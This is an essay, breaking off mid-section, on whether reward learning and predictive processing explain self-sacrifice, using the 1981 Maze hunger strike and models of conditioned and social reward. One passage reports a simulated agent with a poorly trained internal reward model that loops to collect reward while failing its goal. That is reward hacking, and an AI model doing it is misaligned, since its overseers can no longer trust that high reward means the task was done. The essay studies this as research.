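# Can reward learning and prediction error explain self-sacrifice and the pursuit of abstract goals?

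## What hunger strikers and martyrs are meant to show about reward

Two influential families of theory in psychology and neuroscience offer explanations of why people want what they want. According to theories based on reinforcement learning, people begin life with a few built-in sources of reward, such as food and warmth, and learn from experience to want whatever leads to them. In theories based on predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and people act to make those predictions come true. People who starve to death for a political demand look like counterexamples to both, as do people who go to their execution for a cause and even people who spend their working lives on an abstract problem that may never be solved. Whether they are counterexamples depends on what such people actually give up, which is partly a medical question, and on the theories' exact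 claims.

### The Maze prison strike of 1981

On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, the leader of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, stopped eating. Exactly five years earlier, the British government had ended "special category" status, which treated paramilitary prisoners differently from ordinary criminals. The prisoners wanted that status back, and they made five demands, all for things that a person would not ordinarily give his life for. *The Hunger Strike of 1981*, from Ulster University's CAIN archive on the conflict, lists the demands as wearing their own clothes, associating freely within a block of cells, doing no prison work, having educational and recreational facilities, and getting back the time off their sentences that they had lost. The Irish Post's *On this day in 1981, the Maze Prison hunger strikes* has a slightly different list, with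 one visit, one letter and one parcel a week as a separate demand.

Sands died on 5 May, after 66 days, and nine more men had died by 20 August. According to Melaugh's list for *The Hunger Strike of 1981*, the ten were between 23 and 30 years old and lasted between 46 and 73 days. Seven belonged to the IRA and three to the smaller Irish National Liberation Army. Thirteen others took part and survived. Four came off the fast because their families intervened, two because they fell dangerously ill, and one after 55 days because it was clear that his family would intervene. The last six ended their fast on 3 October, mainly, according to CAIN, because the strikers had realised that every family would ask for treatment once a man lost consciousness. Melaugh gives the reasons only briefly, but records nobody who started eating because he was hungry. Nineteen of the 23 men began after Sands had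 died, so they knew the fast could kill them. Three days after the strike ended, the Northern Ireland Secretary, James Prior, announced measures that went a long way towards meeting the strikers' demands.

The strikers drew wide public attention and had support from other people while they lived. Voters in Fermanagh and South Tyrone elected Sands to the British Parliament on 9 April with 30,492 votes, and about 100,000 people came to his funeral, according to Melaugh's chronology of the strike. *Ten Men Dead* (Beresford, 1987) describes the concert that the men on his wing held for him from behind their cell doors on his 27th birthday, nine days in. It also quotes the statement in which the prisoners called themselves "not motivated by selfish reasons for selfish ends". Stopping would have had social consequences. *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* (Reyes, 1998) draws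 on the experience of Red Cross doctors to describe how fellow prisoners, guards and families all watch a striker, and how a group can "volunteer" a man who would not have chosen to fast. That does not seem to have happened to Sands. He assured his mother that he was acting of his own free will, and the IRA leadership outside the prison had not wanted the strike.

### Hunger during a long fast

How much a striker refuses each day depends on how much he wants food that day. Clinical studies suggest that hunger eases during a fast, at least over the first two weeks. When food stops, insulin falls and the body shifts part of its energy supply from carbohydrate to ketones, which the liver makes from fat. *Long-Term Fasting-Induced Ketosis in 1610 Subjects* reports that blood ketones in 32 patients rose steadily from about the second day of a fast to the twelfth, and suggests that this could explain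 why people who fast feel less hungry. *Impact of modified short-term fasting*, a pilot study of cancer patients, reports that discomfort is worst on days two and three, and adds that how ketones dampen appetite is not fully understood. In *Excretion of Heavy Metals and Glyphosate in Urine and Hair*, participants' mean hunger score fell from 2.0 before a ten-day fast to 0.8 at the end of it.

Those participants knew when they would eat again, and they fasted for only ten or twelve days, compared with 46 or 73. *The Diary of Bobby Sands* goes a little further, to day 17. On 5 March Sands admits craving brown bread, butter, Dutch cheese and honey, but two days later he has no hunger pangs. On the 11th he feels a "natural desire to eat" now and again. On the 14th a plate of pie and beans looks inviting, and he is glad when it is taken away. On the 17th he writes that the body suffers from the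 temptation of food and from other things that "gnaw at it perpetually". Throughout this time, prison staff left unusually large meals on a table in front of him. His weight fell from 64 kg on 2 March to about 58 kg on the 16th.

So the pangs seem to fade, but the appeal of a good meal does not fade entirely. This fits *Where does value come from?*, in which the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield note that the worth of a hamburger depends on whether the eater is hungry, but also that people will sneak an extra bite of dessert when they are full. There is much less evidence about hunger in the last weeks. The British Department of Health's *Guidelines for the clinical management of people refusing food* (2009) mention that a shortage of vitamins and minerals may itself take away the appetite.

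Hunger strikers also endure more than hunger. Muscle strength and resistance to infection decline measurably within three days, the Department of Health warns, and apathy and depression can follow. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* also lists nausea, headaches, dizziness and sensitivity to cold. A well-nourished person who drinks enough usually runs little risk of dying for six to eight weeks. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts* puts average survival at two to three months on fluids alone and about a week without them. By the second week, then, a striker is probably turning down a moderately attractive meal each day, but he is giving up far more in the rest of his life and everything he might have enjoyed in it.

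Near the end, a hunger striker may no longer be making a daily choice, because long fasting can cause delusions and clouded consciousness that impair the ability to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a refusal that a prisoner recorded while competent stays binding after that point. In the Maze in 1981, several families overrode the strikers' refusals. The decision that needs explaining is the one a striker makes while clear-headed and then repeats for weeks.

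Sands is an imperfect test case because he believed in God, and joked in the diary that he would get "a great feed up above". If he really expected heaven, a theory of reward can easily explain his choice. The objection is stronger with someone who is sure that death is the end, such as a courier in an underground movement who still chooses execution over giving up names. A less dramatic example, without martyrdom or public acclaim, is a mathematician who works for thirty years on one conjecture, passes up better-paid and more sociable work, and may well die without a proof. Juechems and Summerfield observe that people will toil at tasks whose only apparent reward is finishing them, such as solving a puzzle or climbing a mountain. The mathematician may not get even that reward. Unlike a hunger striker, she eats normally, but her case still raises the question of how an idea can hold a person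 for decades with so little reward.

### Reward, value and the learning rule

Here, "reward" means the signal inside the brain or agent that drives learning, not the object or event that triggers it, such as a meal or a medal. Primary reward is the signal that innate mechanisms produce without prior learning, as when a hungry person eats. A conditioned reward is an event that has become rewarding because it occurred together with other rewards. Money and praise are common examples.

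Value is the estimated sum of future reward from a state or an action, with distant reward usually counting for less. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Haas (2023) uses coffee to explain how value differs from reward. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

Reinforcement learning offers a rule by which the grinding could acquire that value. Each time an agent moves from one state to the next, it computes an error:

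error = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward on that step, V is the agent's current estimate of value, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The agent then adds α times the error to V(current state), so a negative error lowers the value. α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, drinking the coffee gives a reward of 1, nothing follows it, and all values start at zero. On the first morning the agent learns nothing at the grinder, because a full cup has no value yet. Drinking produces an error of 1, so V(full cup) rises to 0.5. On the second morning the move from grinder to full cup brings no reward, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(grinder) rises to 0.225. After many mornings the errors vanish and the values settle at 1 for the cup and 0.9 for the grinder, even though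 the grinder step itself is never rewarded.

The agent can learn before the final outcome arrives. In an example Haas borrows from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, then lowers it to 60% on Tuesday. She can then lower her Monday forecast for similar weeks without waiting for Saturday. Neuroscientists took up the rule because theoretical and experimental work in the mid-1990s showed that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows this kind of error. Haas considers this the most significant link between the algorithm and the brain, though she thinks the framework would still be useful if the brain did not literally run the algorithm.

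In model-free learning, an agent stores a value for each state or action, learned from experience, and picks the option with the highest value. In model-based learning, the agent uses its picture of how the world works to imagine where each action would lead, and chooses on that basis. A hunger striker has no experience of starving to death and a lifetime of evidence that eating is rewarding, so he could weigh a government concession against his own death only by imagining the outcomes. But model-based learning alone does not explain his choice, because a model-based agent still scores each imagined future by the reward it would bring to that agent, and that reward stops when the agent dies.

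Some invented numbers give an idea of the gap. Let an ordinary day in prison be worth 1 and a day of fasting −1, and let γ be 0.99 per day. Sixty-six days of fasting followed by death then come to about −48, while eating and living on for decades comes to about +100. To tip the balance, each day on strike would have to bring extra reward worth about three ordinary days. With γ at 0.999, for a man who cares more about his distant future, it would have to bring nearly seventeen. (If life in prison were worth less than nothing, the sum could turn round and death would be an escape. That describes some suicides. Reyes excludes prisoners who starve themselves out of extreme depression from his definition of a hunger striker, and the Maze prisoners had announced that they would fast to the death unless the government met their demands.)

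### Reward prediction error and sensory prediction error

The error in the learning rule is a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected. Predictive processing depends instead on sensory prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain predicts it will sense and what it senses. Writers often shorten both to "prediction error", and readers then take a finding about one as support for a theory about the other.

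A prisoner who expects stew but gets pie and beans has a sensory prediction error whether or not he likes pie. This error has no positive or negative sign, because a sensory mismatch is not in itself good or bad. He has a reward prediction error only if the meal is better than he expected, which makes the error positive, or worse, which makes it negative.

Reward and sensory prediction errors also play different roles. An agent that learns from reward aims to collect reward, not to make its reward prediction errors small. It uses those errors to correct its estimates. In predictive processing, and in active inference, its main formal version, the purpose of perception and action is to reduce sensory prediction error. A person can do this by changing the prediction or by acting until the senses match it.

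Starvation also seems to be a problem for this view. If a living body predicts that it will be fed and warm, a long fast keeps producing signals that contradict the prediction, and eating is the quickest way to stop them. Defenders of the theory emphasize that the influence of these signals depends on their precision, meaning how much confidence the brain gives them.

### The objection in premises

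Put as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. Reward, or the reduction of sensory prediction error, drives everything that people do.
2. All reward goes back to primary reward, and primary reward comes only from a short list of bodily needs, such as food, warmth and freedom from pain.
3. Hunger strikers and martyrs forgo primary reward and gain nothing later that makes up for it.
4. Eating, or giving in, would reduce their sensory prediction error more than holding out does.
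5. So if premise 1 were the whole truth, these people would eat or give in. They do not, and the theory is therefore false or incomplete.

Premises 2 and 3 carry the case against reward theories, and premise 4 the case against predictive processing. The conclusion leaves a choice open. An incomplete theory might be right about most behaviour and lack only some source of reward that matters in these cases; a false one would be wrong about how people choose. Five positions differ over where the argument breaks down:

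- On the view that a cause can acquire value through learning, premise 3 fails, because acts of loyalty have become conditioned rewards that the striker receives while he is still alive.
- Those who appeal to innate social rewards reject premise 2, since they would put the company and approval of comrades on the list of primary rewards beside food.
- On the setpoint view premise 2 fails for another reason: approaching any desired state can produce reward, and people can acquire desired states, such as moral worth, that are not bodily needs.
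- Defenders of predictive processing reject premise 4, because a man who confidently predicts that he will not eat would create a larger error by eating.
- Those who hold that devotion to a cause is not a weighing of rewards reject premise 1 and welcome the conclusion, since on their view people treat some commitments as sacred values, closed to any trade.

Premise 3 looks weaker for Sands than the bare story of a man starving in a cell suggests, because he had letters, a concert, a seat in Parliament and the admiration of men he admired. It is far from obvious whether these added up to several ordinary days' worth of reward every day for 66 days. Such rewards are even harder to find for the courier if nobody will ever learn that she kept silent.

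### What an explanation might deliver

People who argue about these cases can easily misunderstand one another, because explaining a hunger strike may mean predicting who will go on one, describing how the striker decides, or tracing where the commitment came from. A theory can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

A theory that merely allows for sacrifice does not predict which prisoners will join a hunger strike. In the summer of 1978, more than 300 republican prisoners in the Maze were refusing to wear prison clothes or follow the normal regulations. Twenty-three men took part in the strike of 1981, although hundreds shared their cause and grievances. Haas reports that proponents of reinforcement learning credit it with successful predictions about the brain's reward system, whereas predictive processing has often only explained findings that were already known. Those predictions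 count in favour of reinforcement learning, but they concern how the reward system works and do not help predict which prisoner will volunteer.

A mechanism would explain what went on in Sands on 14 March between his seeing the pie and beans and the plate leaving his cell untouched. We could understand that and still be unable to predict anything about other prisoners. A questionnaire might identify likely martyrs without explaining how they decide.

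Reward theories are most open to criticism over where the commitment comes from. Juechems and Summerfield complain that reinforcement learning, taken as a theory of living things, does not specify the origin of the reward function, the rule that fixes how much reward each outcome yields. In machine learning a researcher writes this rule, but an animal has to work out for itself what an apple or an embrace is worth. They call this the reward paradox. The same gap makes it too easy to answer the objection that reward cannot explain a hunger strike. A modeller who gives "Irish freedom" a large enough reward can reproduce everything Sands did without explaining how the freedom of Ireland came to outweigh bread and cheese for a man of 27. Sands raised a similar question in his last entry. He had decided that the mind matters more than the body in a hunger strike, and he wondered where the right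 state of mind comes from. He wrote that it perhaps came from the desire for freedom, but he was not certain.

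## How a cause could acquire value through learning

A learning theorist would look for the origin of Sands's resolve in the years before the strike. Take an invented boy who grows up in a republican district of Belfast. When he sings rebel songs, his uncles clap. When he carries a flag at a funeral, older boys he admires let him walk with them. Later the police question him for two days, he tells them nothing, and he comes home to a relieved family and a party. Nobody is trying to make him a martyr, but the ideas of Irish freedom and not letting the others down are present each time something good happens to him. If value spreads from rewards to whatever regularly comes before them, those ideas should gain some of that value. By the time he refuses food for them, holding out is itself rewarding, and premise 3 of the objection is false.

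This explanation needs no special faculty for self-sacrifice, and it accounts for why people adopt different causes. Boys of the same age a mile away were learning to love a different flag. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) argue that learning must explain much of what people find rewarding, because this differs widely across cultures and physical surroundings alone are unlikely to explain the differences.

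### Wanting something for its own sake

But the boy might be loyal only because loyalty gets him applause, in which case we would expect him to give it up once he can no longer get applause. The theory works only if he comes to want the cause for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) looks for evidence that learning can produce this change.

His best evidence comes from rats. Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water, until the cue became a conditioned reward. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off the sugar water. Finally, they let the rats press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats still pressed it, which suggests that they didn't want the cue only because it led to sugar.

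A longer chain of associations can make learned responses even less dependent on food. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals first learned that a visual cue predicts food and then, with no food present, that a tone predicts the cue. When Rescorla made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the cue but still responded to the tone. So something two steps removed from the original reward may still influence behavior after the reward has lost its value, though nobody has yet tested whether an animal in this position would work to hear the tone. Signals also seem to gain value from relief as well as pleasure, because animals prefer options that produce a signal they have learned to associate with the absence of an electric shock. For the boy who came home from the police station, silence could be such a signal.

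Experimenters have studied conditioned reward with lights and sounds, and Rigoli admits that it is unclear how an abstract idea could take their place. He suggests that people generalise. Someone whose family approves when she goes to church, wears traditional clothes and obeys her parents may work out that these all involve "respecting tradition", and then pursue tradition in situations where nobody has ever praised her. The boy could generalise from songs and funerals to "the cause" of Irish freedom in the same way. Rigoli calls this proposal speculative, and no experiment has tested it.

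### Montague and the hunger striker's dopamine

Read Montague, a neuroscientist who helped to connect dopamine with the learning rule in the 1990s, applied this line of thought to hunger strikes. The fourth chapter of his book *Why Choose This Book?* (2006) is titled "Sharks Don't Go on Hunger Strikes: And Why We Can". A review of the book in *American Scientist* (2007) quotes his claim that "we can choose to veto our instincts for survival based on an idea". In his view, a hunger striker relies on the same dopamine neurons as a monkey getting a treat, and *Seed* (2008) quotes him as saying that the striker's "brain simply values the cause more than it values dinner".

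Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys slices of apple from a dispenser that clicked as it cut them. At first their dopamine neurons fired when the apple arrived, but after some training they fired at the click. Montague proposes that in humans this shift can repeat many times, until an idea is a stronger reward than food. He explains in the Huberman Lab interview *How Dopamine & Serotonin Shape Decisions, Motivation & Learning* that this chain of shifts can grow because the learning rule compares each expectation with the next one, not only with the final outcome.

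Schultz's result does not fully support Montague's claim. The click excites a monkey's dopamine neurons because apple follows, and if the apple stopped coming, the monkey would learn to expect nothing from the click. For a man to starve himself for a cause, the cause must stand in for reward even when no reward follows. A column in Scientific American claims that ideas do this by taking over the role of the reward signals that feed the dopamine neurons, even ideas as bad as those of the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves believing they would join a spaceship. But the recordings behind the theory come mostly from animals in short, simple tasks. So far, we can only infer from a hunger striker's refusal to eat that his brain values the cause more than food.

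If the mere thought of freedom produced reward, the striker could get that reward by daydreaming about freedom while eating. An animal that rewarded itself in this way would soon starve, so the brain has to distinguish between imagining freedom and doing something that might bring it about. It could perhaps learn this, as animals learn which signals are not followed by reward, but then the reward for loyal acts also ought to depend on whether they help bring about freedom.

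### Rachlin's patterns of acts

In 2002, the psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed that learning could explain heroic acts, though he accepted that such an act may never bring any reward to the person who performs it. In his example, a woman enters a house that is on fire to rescue a child who is not her own. He argued that the act has negative value for her on its own, so she would stay outside if she considered only that act. But it belongs to a lifelong pattern of behavior, which she values so much that she would rather risk death than break it.

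Rachlin modelled altruism on self-control. On any given evening an alcoholic would rather have a drink than refuse it, but he prefers a sober year to a drunken one. In Rachlin's definition, a person has a self-control problem if she prefers a long activity as a whole to spending the same time repeating a brief one, but at each moment prefers the brief activity to an equally short piece of the long one. Choosing the long activity is altruistic if it also does more for a group. A hunger striker has this kind of self-control problem if he would rather have a meal today than fast for the day, but would rather have a life of loyalty than a life of meals.

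Rachlin studied the conflict with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between X and Y. Y earns N points and X earns N + 3, where N is the number of times the player chose Y in the last ten turns. X always earns more on the current turn, but someone who always picks X ends up with 3 points a turn, while someone who always picks Y gets 10. In experiments with this kind of game, people made the far-sighted choice more often when the turns came in groups of three than when they were evenly spaced. After making it once within a group, they were more likely to make it again. Rachlin took this as a small-scale model of how people learn to treat many choices as one.

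Rachlin thought that such a pattern, once formed, is rewarding in itself and does not depend on praise. Home, school and church may reward a boy for patriotism, but a soldier under fire can tell that he is no longer at school and that any approval he might win is tiny beside the risk of death. Rachlin compared the pattern to a symphony recording, which would be ruined for him if the last three minutes were missing. On this view, a hunger striker would find it harder to quit on the fiftieth day than on the fifth, because a meal would spoil a longer fast.

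It is less clear why this pattern should be worth a life. Rachlin measured value by choice. For him, one pattern has more value than another if a person offered both as wholes would choose it. By that measure the striker values loyalty because he chooses it, which comes close to redescribing his behaviour. Rachlin also thought that most people would choose to be heroes if they could choose a whole life at once, and that heroes differ in not deciding case by case. Critics replied that altruism should then be absent in young children and grow with age, as self-control does, and that the evidence contradicts this. They preferred to explain self-control by its effect on the future. A drinker who gives in today loses confidence that he will hold out tomorrow, and with it the benefits of sobriety. That seems right for a drinker with thirty years ahead of him, but a striker on his sixtieth day has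 almost no future to protect, so Rachlin's account works better for him.

### When the praise stops

The learning rule itself creates a difficulty for the idea that praise can sustain a strike. For a single act with nothing after it, the rule reduces to

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Let α be 0.5, let praise be worth 10, and let a loyal act start with no value. After the first praised act its value is 5, and after the second it is 7.5. A meal is worth 6, so the striker now prefers loyalty to food. Then the guards isolate him and the praise stops. One unpraised act lowers the value to 3.75. The meal is now worth more, so he should eat. Psychologists call it extinction when a learned response fades after its reward stops, and Rigoli reports that conditioned rewards undergo it too.

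Slower learning helps a little. If α is 0.01 and the value starts at 10, it takes 51 unpraised days, at one loyal act a day, to fall below the meal's 6. That is about as long as a hunger strike, but much shorter than a mathematician's career. Not everyone faces this problem, however. Sands never stopped receiving praise, and if the courier has to keep silent for only one night, there may be no time for extinction, which takes repeated disappointments.

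People are seldom rewarded every time they act, and animals rewarded only now and then keep responding for longer after the reward stops than animals rewarded every time. Occasional praise might therefore help explain why loyalty lasts, but the simple rule does not predict this effect. If praise follows half of the striker's loyal acts, their value averages about 5, which is already less than the meal's, and each unpraised act still halves it. Explaining the longer persistence requires assuming that the learner keeps track of how often runs without reward occur. If praise used to follow one act in ten, at random, a run of twenty unpraised acts would occur by chance about one time in eight, and the striker could reasonably wait for more praise. A run of 66 would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. Praise this rare would also have to be worth more than 60 each time for loyalty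 to beat the meal on average. Occasional reward may fit the mathematician's case better, since a lemma that works out every year or two could be a very large reward.

Extinction also seems less final than the rule suggests. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue in one place often respond again when they meet it somewhere else, or after some time has passed. Rigoli thinks conditioned rewards may come back in the same way, although nobody has established this. He also points to a large body of research finding that people form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them for life, which the rule does not predict.

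Planning alone would make the hunger striker give up sooner. A model-free learner needs some days without praise before loyalty loses its value, whereas a planner who knows that nobody can reach him will foresee the lack of praise and eat on the first evening. He holds out only if the future he imagines contains something he values highly for its own sake, such as the prisoners staying loyal. Rigoli thinks this can happen in two steps. First, repeated pairing gives an event a stored value. Later, when the person plans, that stored value becomes part of the reward function, and he treats the event as an end in itself. The rats that pressed for a cue after they no longer wanted sugar fit this account well. But if the stored value fades without praise, the planner's reasons for holding out fade too, so he needs something that protects that value.

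### A model of other people's approval

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose such a protection. Children learn much from their caregivers' smiles and scoldings, yet they keep behaving well after they leave home. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a child builds an internal model of the caregiver's approval, which continues to produce reward when the caregiver is away. The idea is based partly on how developers train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, a network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions then serve as the reward.

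They tested the proposal on simulated agents. Each agent moves about a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green goal square in random positions. An episode lasts 20 steps. Every step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square. There are no other rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets steadily better at reaching the square while the caregiver is there. When the caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, the agent's performance quickly drops to zero, a very pure form of extinction.

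A second type of agent also trains a neural network to predict how much reward the caregiver would give for its action in its current situation. After the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction replaces the missing reward. This agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

Agents with an internal model could also learn new things without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. They compared the agents with an internal model to "frozen" agents, which could no longer learn, and "oracle" agents, which still received the caregiver's true rewards. Over ten runs, the agents with an internal model did significantly better than the frozen agents and not significantly worse than the oracles. In another test, the caregiver gave a reward when a second agent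 reached its goal, which required the first agent to carry a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, ordinary agents stopped helping, but agents with an internal model continued.

The method can also go wrong. When the network had only a twelfth of the training data, the agent collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less and less often, because it had found a loop of moves that its faulty model scored highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn of a related mistake in the boulder task, where an agent praised by the caregiver for moving the boulder might have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. A movement that praises its members for fasting, and not for what the fast is meant to achieve, could similarly teach them to value fasting for its own sake.

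With an internal model, the striker in the example goes on receiving his own estimate of what his comrades would think, so the value of loyalty stays above 6 and he refuses the meal. But the simulation avoids extinction by design. The network learns only from rewards that the caregiver gave, so the agent treats silence as missing information and not as a reward of zero. That is a sensible way for a man in solitary confinement to understand silence, but whether people's internal models work this way is exactly what is in question. It is also unclear what should happen when people are present and disapprove. In the simulation, internal reward counts only while the caregiver is away, so a striker whose mother sits beside him and begs him to eat ought to give in. The agents also sacrifice very little, since reaching the goal is worth just under nine steps forward and no agent goes hungry.

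### Taking over what other people want

In all these accounts, the cause has to occur together with something the learner already likes. Rigoli also describes a route without this pairing, which he calls imitative incentive learning, in which a person sees what somebody else is pursuing and begins to want it too.

The evidence for this is thin, and Rigoli acknowledges that many of the studies allow another explanation. In Bandura's 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, although nobody had rewarded the adult. The children may have adopted the adult's wish to hurt the doll, or they may only have copied the movements. In a later study by Aarts and colleagues, people who read about a person seeking money pursued money harder afterwards, but only if they were already keen on it. Rigoli says this result, if anything, counts against his account.

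Rigoli relies most on experiments by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to get them. After that, they did better at a new task when correct answers earned a disc. They had never exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they wanted discs for their own sake. But the children may have guessed that the discs were good for something, or may just not have wanted to be left out.

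If the effect is real, it should apply well to political causes, because people usually learn about a cause from others who already care about it. Most of the Maze strikers began their fast after Sands had died, and watching him may have made them want the five demands more. But they may equally have wanted to honour his death or to earn the same admiration, and the order of events doesn't show which of these motives they had. Copying can also explain only how a commitment spreads, not how the first person came to hold it.

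### Reward after death

Someone making a decision has only estimates of the rewards that would follow, and he can make an estimate for a future in which he is dead. Self-sacrifice therefore doesn't necessarily rule out theories in which people act for future reward, even though a dead man receives no praise from his comrades or from his internal model of them, and will never see the prisoners in their own clothes.

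Suppose experience has taught a prisoner on hunger strike to give 8 points to any future in which his comrades win, 5 to any in which he has kept his word, and 6 to any in which he is warm and well fed. He imagines keeping his word and the strike succeeding after his death, which scores 8 + 5 = 13. He then imagines giving in and going home to warmth and food while the strike collapses, which scores 6. He therefore chooses to starve. The sum doesn't depend on whether he will be there to enjoy the result. People do something similar when they write a will, because they are choosing between outcomes they won't live to see.

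If the value of an imagined future can motivate the striker, the strike does not have to bring extra reward every day, and the fast can be miserable from beginning to end. On the invented numbers given earlier for a 66-day fast, with γ at 0.99, the future after his death would have to be worth about 290, nearly three times the 100 for living on. For a more patient man, with γ at 0.999, living on is worth about 1,000 and the future without him would have to be worth about 1,140. The more he cares about the distant future, the smaller the margin by which the cause has to outweigh the rest of his life. Valuing imagined futures also helps explain the courier, who needs no audience if she has learned to give a high score to futures in which her friends are safe.

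By the theory's own standard, however, these scores are mistaken, because a dead agent receives no future reward. On this account, dying for a cause is an error that experience cannot correct. An agent normally discovers that it has overestimated something when the reward fails to arrive, but it cannot learn this from its own death. It also learns little from other people's deaths, because it survives them and may well see their side win.

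Reasoning could correct these learned scores, though. The courier is sure that death is the end, so she knows enough to score her own future at zero. If she keeps silent anyway, either her learned scores are too strong for her knowledge to override, or she was never acting for a reward that she would collect. The second possibility concerns what people aim at, and not only how they learn. She could also have learned from a lifetime of pain, fright and funerals that dying is terrible. If loyalty outweighs all that in her, but not in a colleague with much the same upbringing who talks, the two must have learned different things.

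## How innate social rewards could support sacrifice

The courier and the colleague who talks may differ innately. Some people feel pain more than others do, and some might likewise be born to get more pleasure from seeing a friend happy or having a friend think well of them. If the brain produces reward for such things without prior learning, premise 2 of the objection fails because its list of primary rewards is too short, and a hunger striker gives up some primary rewards to get others.

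Anyone can rescue a theory by adding to the list of rewards, so this proposal needs an account of how a brain could produce the new ones. Steven Byrnes, who studies human motives in the hope of making future AI systems safer, gives a step-by-step account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, published on the internet forum LessWrong in 2024 and later as a preprint. His account is a hypothesis, and he does not know where in the brain some of its parts are. He calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

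### From another person's feelings to a reward

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes largely specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies primary reward, and it can easily respond to an empty stomach because the body signals hunger directly. But a person's brain represents a friend's opinion only as a pattern of activity in the cortex. Each brain forms these patterns differently, so genes cannot specify which one means "Liam is proud of me".

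Suppose Liam is a friend of a hunger striker in solitary confinement. On Byrnes's account, the striker's brain could get from a thought about Liam to a reward like this:

1. Innate circuits respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another human".
2. A learning mechanism picks up which thoughts tend to accompany this signal, and from then on the thoughts alone can switch it on. (Someone who is afraid of spiders similarly gets nervous on hearing that there is one behind him.) The striker can therefore set off the signal by thinking of Liam in an empty cell.
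3. The signal turns his attention away from his own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that is active in his cortex at that moment is one he associates with Liam, and not his own hunger.
4. Another learning mechanism has spent years linking his own conscious feelings to the matching signals in the innate circuits. It now responds to the feeling he associates with Liam. Because the "another human" signal is on, the innate circuits treat this feeling as Liam's.
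5. If those circuits class Liam as a friend, his apparent pleasure produces reward and his displeasure produces negative reward. If they class him as an enemy, the signs flip. The effect grows with arousal, a jump in alertness that depends on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes notes that he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings than to his neighbour's, though he likes them both.

The third step may seem implausible for a starving man, but Byrnes argues that people rarely notice such short gaps in attention. If he is right, introspection can't confirm that the gaps occur.

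He presents the last step as a diagram, but it amounts to roughly this:

social reward = (friend or enemy) × arousal × (the other person's apparent pleasure)

In this example, the first term runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend, and the other numbers are invented. Liam, at 0.8, is pleased that the striker is holding out. His arousal is 2 and his pleasure is 3, so the product of the three terms is 4.8. A guard, at −0.5, is annoyed by the untouched plate. His arousal is 2 and his pleasure is −3, so the product is 3. But the striker's mother, at 1, is desperate. Her arousal is 3 and her pleasure is −4, so the product is −12, which brings the total to −4.2.

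The circuit also limits which innate rewards a theorist can add to the list. According to Byrnes, the innate circuits can respond to what another person seems to feel, but not directly to what that person sees or thinks, because they cannot interpret things like saxophones or constitutions. So there could be no innate reward for Irish freedom as such. These circuits could reward a man for serving the cause only through somebody's feelings about it.

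### Sympathy, approval and enemies

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward that the circuit produces. Sympathy reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and approval reward makes them want their friends to think well of them. The other two are rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them.

The same circuit can produce approval reward without any extra mechanism, because it is most active when another person is paying attention to us. If Liam looks the striker in the eye, turns to face him or calls his name, the striker's circuit responds strongly while Liam is thinking about him. After many such moments, the striker will want Liam to be pleased with him, as well as wanting Liam to be pleased in general. Byrnes thinks that people differ in the balance between these two desires. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts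 strongly to eye contact should end up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

Believing that a faraway friend is happy is enough to produce sympathy reward. The striker can therefore get some now by picturing the men on his wing in their own clothes, if he believes that his fast will bring this about. But his mother is suffering too, so sympathy could as easily end the strike as sustain it. He might avoid sympathizing with her by no longer reading her letters. Byrnes points out that people often avoid painful sympathy by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the other person is unimportant, an enemy, or doing fine.

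The two rewards that involve enemies fit political prisoners rather well. The Maze prisoners were defying guards and a government they hated, and they would have enjoyed some of that defiance even if nobody had admired them for it. The courier could likewise enjoy defying an interrogator. The mathematician presumably has no such enemy.

### Pride in an empty cell

A striker in solitary confinement gets no praise, so anything he has learned to value because of praise should lose its value through extinction. Byrnes answers that the thought of approval produces real reward.

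He uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might work this way. If a person's brain produced negative reward only while a spider was in view, they would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and they would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. They are safer if the thought of a nearby spider also produces negative reward, because then they keep avoiding it. In the same way, the thought of Liam's approval would keep rewarding the striker for refusing food.

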